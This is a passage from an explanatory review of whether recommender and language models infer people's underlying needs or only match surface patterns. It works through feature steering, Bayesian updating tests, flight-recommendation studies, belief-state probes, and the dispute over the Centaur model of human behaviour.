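Steering with a feature means setting its value by hand, rebuilding the activations and letting the model continue. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science-fiction feature to 5, a very high value, made every recommended film science fiction, though many were also action films or thrillers. For another user, setting it to −2 removed science fiction from the list. Values between −2 and 2 mostly reduced the accuracy and variety of the recommendations by less than 10%, while values beyond 5 could reduce them considerably.

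Linear probes trained on the genre labels correlated with the genres much more strongly than the autoencoder's features did, averaging 0.7, but steered the recommendations about equally well. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it can find features nobody thought to look for.

### A genre or a motive?

The label "science fiction" doesn't explain why someone watches science fiction. One viewer may like special effects, and another may be choosing films for a teenage son. Comparing features with a list of genres can only identify a genre, and the films that activate a feature most strongly may be the same for both viewers.

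The labels also fit the strongest activations best. The higher the value of the science-fiction feature, the more likely the film was to be science fiction, but at lower values the feature was often active for other films. Someone who looks only at the top examples will miss these weaker activations, which might suggest a different label.

Steering a feature doesn't settle what it represents either. Suppose a shop's recommender has a feature that is most active for cribs, nappies and prams. An investigator could call it "baby products" or "expecting a child". Raising its value would probably produce more recommendations for baby products under either label. To choose between the labels, the investigator needs purchase histories from people who buy baby products without expecting a child, and from people who expect a child but haven't bought baby products. If the feature is equally active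 for expectant parents and gift buyers who have bought the same products, it probably represents the products. If it is more active for the expectant parents, and is also active for someone who has bought only a pregnancy book and antenatal classes, "expecting a child" becomes more credible.

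## How can inferring a need be told apart from matching surface patterns?

A whole model, like a single feature, might respond to baby products or to the need behind them, and the only way to tell which is to test it on histories that contain one without the other.

### Four criteria

A model that infers a need should behave differently in four ways from one that matches surface features. For each difference, the table gives a test using the shopper example and a much simpler mechanism that could also pass it.

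| Criterion | A test on the shopper | What could pass without inferring a need |
|---|---|---|
| The model updates as the evidence warrants | Add a gift-wrapping order and check how far the probability of "expecting a child" falls | A table of how many past customers with the same purchases were expecting |
| The output changes when the need changes and the surface stays the same | Keep the crib and the nappies, but have them delivered to someone else | A rule that a second address means a gift |
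| The output stays the same when only the surface changes | Replace the crib and the nappies with a pregnancy book and antenatal classes | A model that recommends the monitor to everyone |
| The inferred need carries over to a new kind of choice | Ask which holiday the shopper would book | An association between cribs and family hotels, learned from text |

The second criterion can't be tested with two identical records, because the model would receive the same tokens and compute the same probabilities. The records have to differ somewhere, and the investigator has to decide which features count as the surface. This is easier when the record includes the options a person turned down. Suppose a traveller books a seven-hour flight for $370. Choosing it over a four-hour flight for $750 suggests that they care about money, while choosing it over a ten-hour flight for $100 suggests that they care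 about time. A model that considers only the booked flight will draw the same inference in both cases.

Each shortcut in the table tends to fail one of the other tests. Recommending the monitor to everyone passes the third test but fails the second. The rule about addresses fails the third when an expectant parent has parcels sent to work. Passing all four tests is much better evidence that a model is inferring the need than passing one, particularly on histories unlike those in the training data. The third test also matters for Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, because a participant's repeated responses might be enough to predict the next key press.

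A failed test can be ambiguous too. A model might infer the pregnancy and still suggest an unsuitable holiday because it knows little about holidays.

### How far the nappies should move the estimate

The first criterion requires a figure for what the evidence warrants. Suppose that, among people who have just bought a crib, 30% are expecting a child of their own and 70% are buying a gift. Of the expectant parents, 60% buy nappies next, compared with 10% of the gift buyers (all figures are again made up). By Bayes' rule,

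P(own child | nappies) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

The nappies should raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.72. A gift-wrapping order, again twenty times as common among gift buyers, should then lower it to about 0.11. A model that only counts baby products would not change its estimate after the gift-wrapping order.

To recommend a product, one has to combine the two possible needs. If 50% of expectant parents and 15% of gift buyers go on to buy a monitor, its probability is

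0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.40.

A shop could get the same probability without considering anyone's needs, by counting how many past customers with a crib and nappies bought a monitor. A correct probability for a common purchase history therefore can't show that a model inferred anything. Counting and inferring needs differ on histories that no past customer had, because the shop has nothing to count.

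Another test compares a model's choices with several possible strategies. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* does this with language models acting as teachers. The model is given the path a learner took through a network of rewarded steps, and reveals one connection to help the learner find a better path. The researchers fit the model's choices with a Bayesian teacher, which works out which connections the learner doesn't know, and with simpler rules, such as one based only on rewards. For the shopper, the competing strategies would be the calculation above and a count of baby products.

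### Is general pattern matching already inference?

One can argue that the distinction disappears once a model's patterns are general enough. *Everything Is Prediction* describes the reasoning. Suppose that each training text depends on some hidden concept z. The best possible prediction of the next token is then

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | z) × P(z | text so far),

where the sum runs over all concepts. This is the same calculation as for the monitor, with z as the need. Training rewards a model for approximating the result, so a model that predicts well across enough different texts is in effect inferring z, whatever arithmetic it uses. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes a related point about learning from examples in the input. A Bayesian predictor is by definition the one that adapts fastest on average across the tasks it might face, so training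 on a wide mixture of tasks pushes a model towards Bayesian behaviour.

This is a good argument about ideal predictors, but actual language models meet its conditions only in part. One condition is that an estimate must not drift in a predictable direction. Before the shopper's next purchase, the probability that they have a child of their own is 0.3. There is a 0.25 probability that they will buy nappies, which would raise the estimate to 0.72. If they don't, it will fall to 0.16. The expected estimate after the purchase is therefore 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.3, the same as before. Another condition is that the order of interchangeable examples must not matter. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass tests of these conditions, and that the order of examples affects their predictions.

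*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* gives a reason to expect another kind of error, in which a model favours a common output over the correct one. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If the input leaves only one possible answer, P(output) shouldn't matter, but a model estimates P(input | output) imprecisely, so common outputs keep some advantage. A recommender might lean towards "expecting a child" even after the shopper has written that the crib is for their sister, because that is the more common explanation.

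If general pattern matching counts as inference, the practical question is how general a model's patterns are, which the four criteria measure.

### Choosing flights for simulated travellers

Qiu and colleagues tested the first criterion in a setting where they could calculate the correct update exactly. Each simulated traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A weight of −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The traveller multiplies each weight by the flight's value for that feature, adds up the results, and chooses the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sets of weights, or 624 without the traveller who is indifferent to everything.

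In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the traveller wanted. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it whether its choices were right.

The Bayesian Assistant, an ideal observer built for comparison, starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally probable. After each choice, it rules out every set that would have led to a different choice and bases its next recommendation on the average of the remaining sets.

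They also further trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the right flight, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Without further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
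|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 → 81 | | |

The small models without further training barely learned from the travellers' choices. Larger ones did somewhat better. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B reached 58% and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%. People who took the assistant's role for 48 of the travellers reached 47%. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help Gemma 2 9B, and neither did asking it to reason step by step. All of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

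A model can infer the traveller's preferences correctly and still score low on this task because it fails to use them to choose the right option. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences in words, only 38% of its recommendations were right.

Imitating the Bayesian Assistant helped because of the kind of mistakes it makes. Its early mistakes are reasonable guesses given the evidence so far, so the model can learn from them how much to conclude from one choice. By contrast, Gemma reached only 45% after training on correct answers with 40% of them replaced by random errors.

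A better measure of updating is whether a model learns more from more informative choices. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about the traveller's attitude to price than a choice between flights that differ in every respect. The original Gemma did not learn more from the more informative choices. Both trained versions learned more from them, and the effect was stronger in the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, although the effect levelled off for the most informative choices.

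### Transfer to hotels, shopping and real travellers

The training also helped with tasks that the models hadn't practised. When choosing hotels, Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% after it learned from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses about flights. When choosing products from an online shop, its accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 84% after training directly on the shopping task. The other two models also improved.

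These results show that a way of learning about people carried over to new tasks, but they don't meet the fourth criterion. Each hotel guest was a new simulated person, and the model learned their preferences from their own hotel choices. To meet the criterion, a model would have to see someone choose cheap flights and then predict which hotel that same person would book. A model could also do well on the shopping task by matching surface patterns. The task scores products by comparing their text with the attributes a simulated customer wants, such as "machine washable", so a model could look for words that the chosen products share.

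Qiu and colleagues found a different pattern with 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The original models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds, whereas the trained models improved. Most participants preferred cheap flights, so a model could often be right by assuming that everyone does.

### Separating a model's beliefs from its use of them

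In an October preprint, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same flight models. Two of them had also worked on the original study. The team set four increasingly demanding requirements: the model acts like the Bayesian Assistant, represents the same beliefs (probability distributions over the traveller's preferences), uses those beliefs, and turns them into a choice in the right way.

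The main results concern the three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The Bayes-trained model, which was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the answer-trained model. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed, it usually favoured the Bayesian Assistant's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the last choice. For the answer-trained model, these figures were 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

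To look for beliefs, the researchers trained probes to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from each model's activations. They measured error as a divergence, where 0 is a perfect match and treating all five possible weights as equally probable scores between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. For the belief after four rounds, the best probes scored 0.25 on the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 on the answer-trained one. Probes on the original Gemma did little better than treating the weights as equally probable, although that model had read the same text. This suggests that the beliefs aren't obvious from the wording, so the original Gemma partly serves as a baseline.

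The next experiment changed the model's beliefs. For each feature, such as price, the researchers averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a preference for high values, and did the same for low values. They then mixed one of these averages in equal parts with the model's own activations, across eight layers and 33 tokens. A good response changed the recommendation when the Bayesian Assistant's would change under the new belief and kept it otherwise, which is the combination the second and third criteria require.

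With both kinds of case weighted equally, the Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time. The answer-trained model scored 52%, close to chance, and blending in a random vector barely changed any recommendations. This suggests that only the Bayes-trained model uses the beliefs that the probes found. However, the researchers had chosen the layers and tokens to suit that model, so the answer-trained model may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens. The probes could also read the beliefs in later layers where changing them no longer had any effect, which is another case of a probe reading a quantity that the model doesn't use at that point.

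To test the last step, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to choose flights from the beliefs they had decoded. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the answer-trained one. The Bayes-trained model therefore makes nearly the best possible use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors come from imprecise beliefs. The larger gain for the answer-trained model shows that it represents more about the traveller than its recommendations reflect.

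Transplanting beliefs between the models supports this. With beliefs from the Bayes-trained model, the answer-trained model's score on the blending test rose from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%. Better beliefs helped, but the two models must also differ in how they use their beliefs.

However, a closer match between the model's decoded beliefs and the Bayesian Assistant's in a given conversation didn't predict a closer match between their choice probabilities. The researchers point out that a model can have accurate beliefs and still face three flights that are almost equally good.

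The researchers also tested whether the model updates its belief after each choice or gathers all the choices at the end and draws one conclusion. Both methods give the same answer under Bayes' rule. When the researchers restricted the model's attention so that it could use only the first method, its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell to 56%, compared with 68% when it could use only the second. This suggests that the model relies more on gathering the evidence at the end, although neither method alone accounts for its performance.

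Llama and Qwen showed broadly similar patterns in a task of choosing among three flights with four features, but nobody has tested whether this holds for less structured tasks.

### Sequences with a known hidden state

A flight recommender trained on a Bayesian's guesses learns from examples of good updating, but most models learn only to predict the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on next-token prediction is enough for a model to represent beliefs about something it never observes.

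They used artificial processes with a few hidden states. Their simplest illustration produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who starts reading partway through has to work out where in the cycle the process is. After "01", the observer can be certain that a random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The observer should predict 0 and 1 with equal probability in both cases, but for different reasons, and the predictions for later digits differ. If η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, the correct update after seeing token x is

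η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. This is Bayes' rule again.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from another process with three hidden states, then looked for a linear map from its 64 activations to the correct η. The correct beliefs for this process form an intricate fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the mapped activations formed nearly the same shape. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the shape collapsed to a point, so the map couldn't have produced it from arbitrary activations.

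A second process had 36 possible beliefs, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The representations therefore preserved distinctions that made no difference to the model's next prediction. Similarly, two of the shopper's possible needs might make the same next purchase equally probable but lead to different purchases in six months. A model trained only on next purchases could still have learned to separate them.

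These were tiny models trained on a single process, and the evidence comes from reading their activations without changing them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a more demanding test, which it calls an inductive bias probe. (Despite the name, this isn't a classifier trained on activations.) It examines which patterns a trained model picks up most readily when it learns something new:

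1. State the suspected structure, for instance that shoppers fall into two groups, expectant parents and gift buyers.
2. Create many small artificial datasets with labels that depend only on that structure. All expectant parents in a dataset might have the label 1 and all gift buyers 0.
3. Train the model briefly on each dataset and see which labels it gives to new cases.
4. Check whether those labels follow the suspected structure.

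If the recommender had learned to distinguish people by need, a few examples of people who bought cribs and nappies should be enough for it to correctly label someone who bought a pregnancy book and antenatal classes. If it had learned product categories, it would apply the same label to everyone who bought baby products.

The sequence models in the study predicted well without learning the law behind their data. One learned to predict planets' orbits but didn't apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new tasks. The results of the two studies are compatible, since a process with three hidden states is much easier to learn completely than planetary motion. Human behaviour is surely closer in difficulty to planetary motion, and nobody can write down the true process behind shoppers' behaviour to compare a model with.

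### Two needs behind the same purchases

Even a perfect observer can't always infer a person's need. Suppose the shopper either is expecting a child or has a pregnant daughter who will live with them after the birth, and would buy a crib, nappies, wipes and a monitor at the same rates in both cases. If the probability that the shopper is expecting starts at 0.3, it is still 0.3 after fifty of these purchases, because each one multiplies the odds by 1. A model that confidently names either need is more confident than the evidence justifies, even if it happens to be right.

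Preferences in the flight task have the same problem. Qiu and colleagues note that a traveller with weights of −1 for all four features always chooses the same flights as one with weights of −0.5. They left out the indifferent traveller, who could make any choice.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general task of inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell pointed out that many different preferences, including complete indifference, can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann went further in 2018 by dropping the assumption that people choose well. A traveller who wants cheap flights and always picks the best option makes the same bookings as one who wants expensive flights and always picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to rule out such alternatives, so inferring what people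 want requires assuming something about how they choose.

For example, the Bayesian Assistant makes the very strong assumption that travellers never make mistakes. If someone who wants cheap flights accidentally clicks on an expensive one even once, the assistant may permanently rule out their true preferences. When Qiu and colleagues made simulated travellers choose wrongly in 10% to 60% of cases, the Bayes-trained Gemma held up better than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from. A model can therefore differ from an ideal observer because it reasons badly or because the observer's assumptions don't fit the person.

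Additional kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, introduced the flight task that Qiu and colleagues adapted, but let users describe the flight they wanted. Suppose the best flight for a user is an expensive one with the airline JetBlue. The choice alone is compatible with a liking for JetBlue, for expensive flights, or for both. If the user asks for "the JetBlue flight", the airline is probably what matters to them. Lin and colleagues modelled this as

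P(words | preferences) = α × P(words chosen to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words chosen to describe the preferences),

then used Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the words. The method was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than treating the words only as instructions about which flight to book. In the shopper's case, a search for "crib for my daughter's baby" would settle what fifty purchases could not.

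### What counts as the right answer

Investigators can't tell whether a model inferred the right need unless they know what the person needed. This is easy with simulated users, because the researchers chose their preferences. Simulated users are well suited to testing whether a model updates correctly, but the result may not apply to people, whose preferences can rarely be described by four fixed numbers.

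Asking people what they prefer gets closer to their needs, but their answers don't fit their behaviour very well. Qiu and colleagues told their 500 participants to choose in line with the preferences they had just stated. Only 60% of the choices matched what the formula predicted from those preferences, against 33% by chance. Some participants may have been careless. The formula could also be wrong about how they chose, since a person who refuses any flight with two stops, however cheap, isn't adding up weighted features. Either way, a model that inferred the stated preferences perfectly and applied the formula would predict only 60% of the choices. An investigator who measures success by predicted choices could wrongly conclude that the model had inferred the preferences poorly.

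The third option is to have language models write the labels, so that far more data can be labelled. Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, did this for about 50,000 sessions of web search, technical questions and film ratings. The six labels describe what a person's actions suggest about their progress, such as "PoorScent" when the available information doesn't meet their need and "ForagingSuccess" when they have found what they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a label for each action, and GPT-4o criticised the proposals and made the final decision.

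The labels agreed with those of three doctoral students in 92.4% of cases on 500 sessions. Zerhoudi and Granitzer had adjusted the prompts on the same sessions until they reached this figure, so agreement on new sessions could be lower. They also say the labels are inferences, not measurements of anyone's mental state.

They then tested whether the labels help to predict what people do next. When a small model received the labels as well as the actions, its F1 score for predicting whether someone would continue rating films rose from 0.655 to 0.698. With the labels shuffled within each session, the score was 0.695. Across the three datasets, correct labels beat shuffled ones by an average of 0.4% at best. Shuffling preserves how often each label occurs in a session, so the comparison may miss some of what the labels contribute. But the labelling models were given each full session, so a label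 on an early action may contain information about later ones.

For films, a high rating is labelled "ForagingSuccess" and a disappointing one "PoorScent". These labels mostly rename a surface feature, so a model could reproduce them without inferring what the viewer wanted. Two language models might also agree because they learned the same stereotypes. Checking the labels against experts doesn't remove this problem, because the experts also saw only the log. Given a crib, a pack of nappies and a gardening book, three doctoral students could all agree that the shopper is expecting a baby when the shopper's sister is the one expecting.

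## What happens to the predictions when surface cues are removed or changed?

Suppose the crib in the shopper's history is for a doll's house. The word "crib" is still there, but the purchase no longer suggests a newborn. A cot described as "suitable from birth" does suggest a newborn, without the word "crib" or "baby". A model that matches words should recommend a baby monitor after the doll's-house crib but not after the cot, while a model that infers what the shopper needs should recommend one only after the cot.

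Histories that differ in one respect like this are called minimal pairs. They test two of the criteria for inferring a need, that the output changes when the need changes and stays the same when only the surface changes. Researchers also use input-removal tests, which delete the information a task requires and check whether the model still predicts better than chance. If it does, either the remaining input must be enough for the prediction or the model must have learned the answer in training. Deletion tests of attribution scores also remove input, but to check a ranking of items.

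### Centaur's results on new people and new experiments

The best-known dispute over such tests concerns Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in a 2024 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained added weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

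They measured fit with the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two keys scores ln 2, about 0.69. The table gives the preprint's results.

| Test data | What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% of participants kept out of training | The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
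| A treasure hunt with magic carpets | The story (training had spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law-school test | The kind of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

On new participants, Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person actually made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a cognitive model.

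The magic-carpet test resembles a minimal pair, since the story changes but the structure of the task stays the same. Centaur's result shows that its predictions don't depend on words such as "spaceship". But they could still depend on something the new story leaves unchanged, such as participants' habit of pressing the same key again.

### Removing the instructions

Centaur's input has two parts. The instructions explain the task, and the procedure text records what the participant saw and did. In one task, the instructions say that the participant will plant trees in two gardens and has to learn which trees grow best in each. In a typical line of the procedure text, the participant sees a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden, presses J to reject it and gets 0 points. Planting it would have earned 50 points.

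In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and altered the input in three ways. They argued that a model that understood its task should fall to about chance without the information it needs, and do worse than the specialised cognitive models.

| Input | What Centaur read | Compared with the cognitive models | Compared with Centaur on the intact input |
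|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed | The procedure text only | Better on all four tasks | Worse on all four |
| Misleading instruction | An order to always output J, then the procedure text | Better on all four tasks | Worse on all four |
| Context removed | Only the participant's choices, such as J, J, I | Better on two of the four | Worse on all four |

The misleading instruction read "You must always output the character J" and applied wherever the marker before a choice appeared. Some press accounts misquote it as an order to choose option A. A model that obeyed would have matched the participants' choices poorly. Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks, both with this instruction and with no instruction.

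Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The three conditions support this to different degrees.

Removing the instructions provides only weak evidence, because the line about the tree reveals most of the task. A person who read twenty such lines could work out the rules. Liu and Ding themselves raise this possibility about an earlier preprint by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*. Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models.

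Liu and Ding added the misleading instruction to close this loophole. Their test shows that Centaur doesn't follow an instruction that contradicts the rest of its input. However, Centaur learned to predict what participants did from texts that address the participant as "you". If a record begins with an instruction to always press J and then shows the person pressing I several times, the sensible prediction is that the person will keep ignoring the instruction.

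The most informative condition keeps only the choices and removes everything about trees, gardens and points. On two tasks, Centaur still predicted people's behaviour better from their key presses alone than specialised models did from the full experiment.

The intact input still gave the best results on every task, so Centaur does use the text that Liu and Ding removed. Liu and Ding suggest intact inputs may have an advantage because they resemble Centaur's training data. They also say their results don't invalidate the general approach of training language models on human behaviour.

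### How repetition alone can predict choices

Suppose a participant presses the same key as on the previous trial 80% of the time (the figures are made up). A rule that always gives the previous key a probability of 0.8 has a negative log-likelihood of

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50,

well below the 0.69 of guessing. If the participant repeats 75% of the time, the best such rule scores 0.56, the same as the average of the cognitive models in the first table. (This is only a rough comparison, because not all of those experiments offer two options.) The rule knows nothing about the task.

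People often repeat a choice because they have found something they like. If one slot machine gives 80 points on average and another gives 20, someone who has learned this will keep choosing the first. "This person wants points" and "this person repeats choices" then predict the same choice, and their predictions differ only if the averages swap. Someone who wants points will switch machines after a few bad results, while the repetition rule predicts that they will stay.

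An average over all trials can hide this difference. If the payouts swap once in a hundred trials, the repetition rule is wrong on only a few of them. Scoring the model on the trials just after the swap is more informative. Another option is to change which key stands for which machine from trial to trial, so that a person who prefers one machine no longer keeps pressing the same key.

A parent who has bought nappies every month for a year will probably buy them next month, and a model can predict this from shopping records without inferring that there is a baby. But a model that only continues the pattern will keep predicting nappies after the child has outgrown them, whereas one that infers a baby could predict that the purchases will stop.

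### Prediction and explanation

Other critics argue that even predicting people's choices perfectly would not explain them. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues point out that a theory of the mind should rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. A model like Centaur could probably learn to reproduce that pattern, or any other regular one, so we learn little from its success with real data about why people behave as they do. Orr and colleagues also note that the *Nature* version softened the preprint's claim to have a unified model of cognition.

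Orr and colleagues object to what the method used to train Centaur could learn, and testing that would require training a new model on behaviour that people never show. One of Binz and colleagues' results shows only that the trained model is not equally good at predicting everything regular. In a study where participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics, Centaur was right about the people in 64% of cases and about the agent in 35%.

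They also observe that Centaur and the participants didn't do quite the same experiments. Participants may have seen pictures and had limited time, while Centaur read a transcript. The transcript could therefore contain cues that the participants never had. Nobody had tested whether people given the transcripts would behave the same way.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) frame the objection as an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a system that gives the same answers as people must produce them in the same way. They report that other language models, which were not trained on the treasure-hunt task but had a description of its structure in their input, fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. Some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good.

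This part of the dispute is about whether Centaur explains human minds, but the same reasoning applies to explaining Centaur itself. A good fit to people's choices doesn't show whether Centaur used the payouts, the repetitions or both.

### Explicit details and hidden states

Shin, Platnick and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can infer a person's feelings. In *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling*, they invented a marketing analyst in Toronto so that they would know what she felt. They first specified each of 75 situations in her life as a set of facts, such as a job interview at which someone feels stressed. A language model then wrote emails, chats and calendar entries to match.

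Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to recover the facts from these documents. They count participants, places and times as surface facts, and emotions and whether a feeling is positive or negative as latent facts, so the study doesn't test needs. They scored both kinds with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. With three solved examples in the prompt, the adjusted score was higher for surface facts than for latent facts by 0.53 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Gemini and 0.70 for Claude. Without examples, the gaps were 0.14, 0.21 and 0.40.

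The adjustment matters a great deal here. The surface facts took 101 different values and the latent ones only 7, which makes a latent fact easier to guess. To correct for this, Shin and colleagues computed

adjusted F1 = F1 × H / H₀,

where H is the entropy of that kind of fact, a measure of how many values it takes and how evenly they occur, and H₀ is the geometric mean of the entropies. If all values were equally common, this would multiply the surface score by about 1.54 and the latent score by about 0.65. A model with an F1 of 0.6 on both would end up with 0.92 and 0.39, a gap of 0.53 that comes entirely from the adjustment. The adjustment also makes the gap grow whenever both raw scores rise, as they may have done when the models received examples.

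Feelings are plausibly harder to recover than places, but these figures don't show how much harder. A safer correction would be to subtract the score a model could get by always naming the most common values. The division into surface and latent facts also depends on the kind of fact, not on whether the documents state it. If an email says "I'm so stressed about this interview", a model can find the emotion by copying a word.

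### AURA and the need behind a question

Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want a location or may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to work this out before it looks anything up. A language model lists the unstated needs the person might have and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the literal answer would fall short of them. The rating determines how many times the agent may look up private facts, such as whether Lin Wei is busy. The researchers tested the agent in a simulated town with five characters, using questions and unstated needs they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini both ran the agent and graded its answers.

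On a pilot set of 25 questions, AURA scored 0.80 out of 1 for addressing the hidden need. An agent that could make up to three lookups but had no separate step for inferring intent scored 0.64. When the researchers removed the solved examples from the prompt for AURA's intent step, its advantage fell from 0.163 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.44).

Examples that overlapped with the test questions worked about as well as examples that didn't, which suggests that the examples hadn't given away the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the model how high its ratings should be. Without the examples, the average rating fell, and only half as many questions reached the threshold for a lookup.

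The model may therefore have inferred the same needs without the examples but rated them as less pressing. One could test this by grading the list of possible needs the model writes before it looks anything up, with and without the examples in the prompt. The pilot was also too small to show that the advantage disappeared completely.

Other results suggest that the rating depends largely on the type of question. The model gave nearly the same rating to all questions of one type. The intent step helped most on questions with a hidden interest in someone's availability (+0.29) and made results worse on questions with an unspoken goal (−0.09). Overall, questions with higher ratings benefited less from the intent step (r = −0.33).

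On a larger set of 100 questions, the full AURA system scored 0.804 and the agent without the intent step scored 0.733. A version that used only the rating and looked things up in a fixed order scored 0.827, so the model's suggestions about what to look up didn't contribute to the gain. Replacing the language model with hand-written rules that matched surface cues lowered AURA's score on the pilot set from 0.80 to 0.37, which means the rating can't be a very simple reaction to wording.

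### Finding preferences by asking

A model can also ask people what they want. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o play users with up to three hidden preferences, who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the question-answering task, the model being tested could ask up to ten questions and updated its answer after each. It succeeded once a judge, also GPT-4o, found that its answer met all the preferences. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two open models with 7 billion parameters.

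Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates of 32% to 98% across their tasks, although some individual results fall outside that range. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded in 87–93% of medical conversations but only 17–50% of shopping conversations. Each figure comes from ten simulated users and three runs. The judge adds uncertainty because three other language models, by majority vote, rated it as having followed its instructions in only 74% of the conversations they checked.

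A model can succeed in this benchmark without much inference. One simulated user asks for restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, dishes and festivals first and didn't ask about diet until its fifth. In both conversations the user then stated the preference. A fixed list of questions that started with diet would have revealed it sooner.

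The benchmark also includes the game of 20 Questions, in which models had to identify a hidden object with or without being told its category. Without the category, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 20% for fruit and from 93% to 13% for landmarks, but it was 97% for animals. The researchers explain that most models start by asking something like whether the object is a living thing, which soon leads to animals. GPT-4o-mini can evidently narrow down the possibilities without the category when its opening question suits the object, so its low score for fruit doesn't show that it lacks this ability.

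### Popular products

Popularity is another surface feature that a recommender can rely on, especially since the names of popular products appear often in the text that language models learn from. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, propose a way to separate popularity from evidence about the user. A language model first writes short statements of what a person might prefer. The method then scores each statement e twice and takes the difference:

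T = q(e | u, i, p) − q₀(e | p).

The first score uses the user u, the item i and the item's popularity p. The second keeps the popularity but replaces the user and the item with neutral stand-ins.

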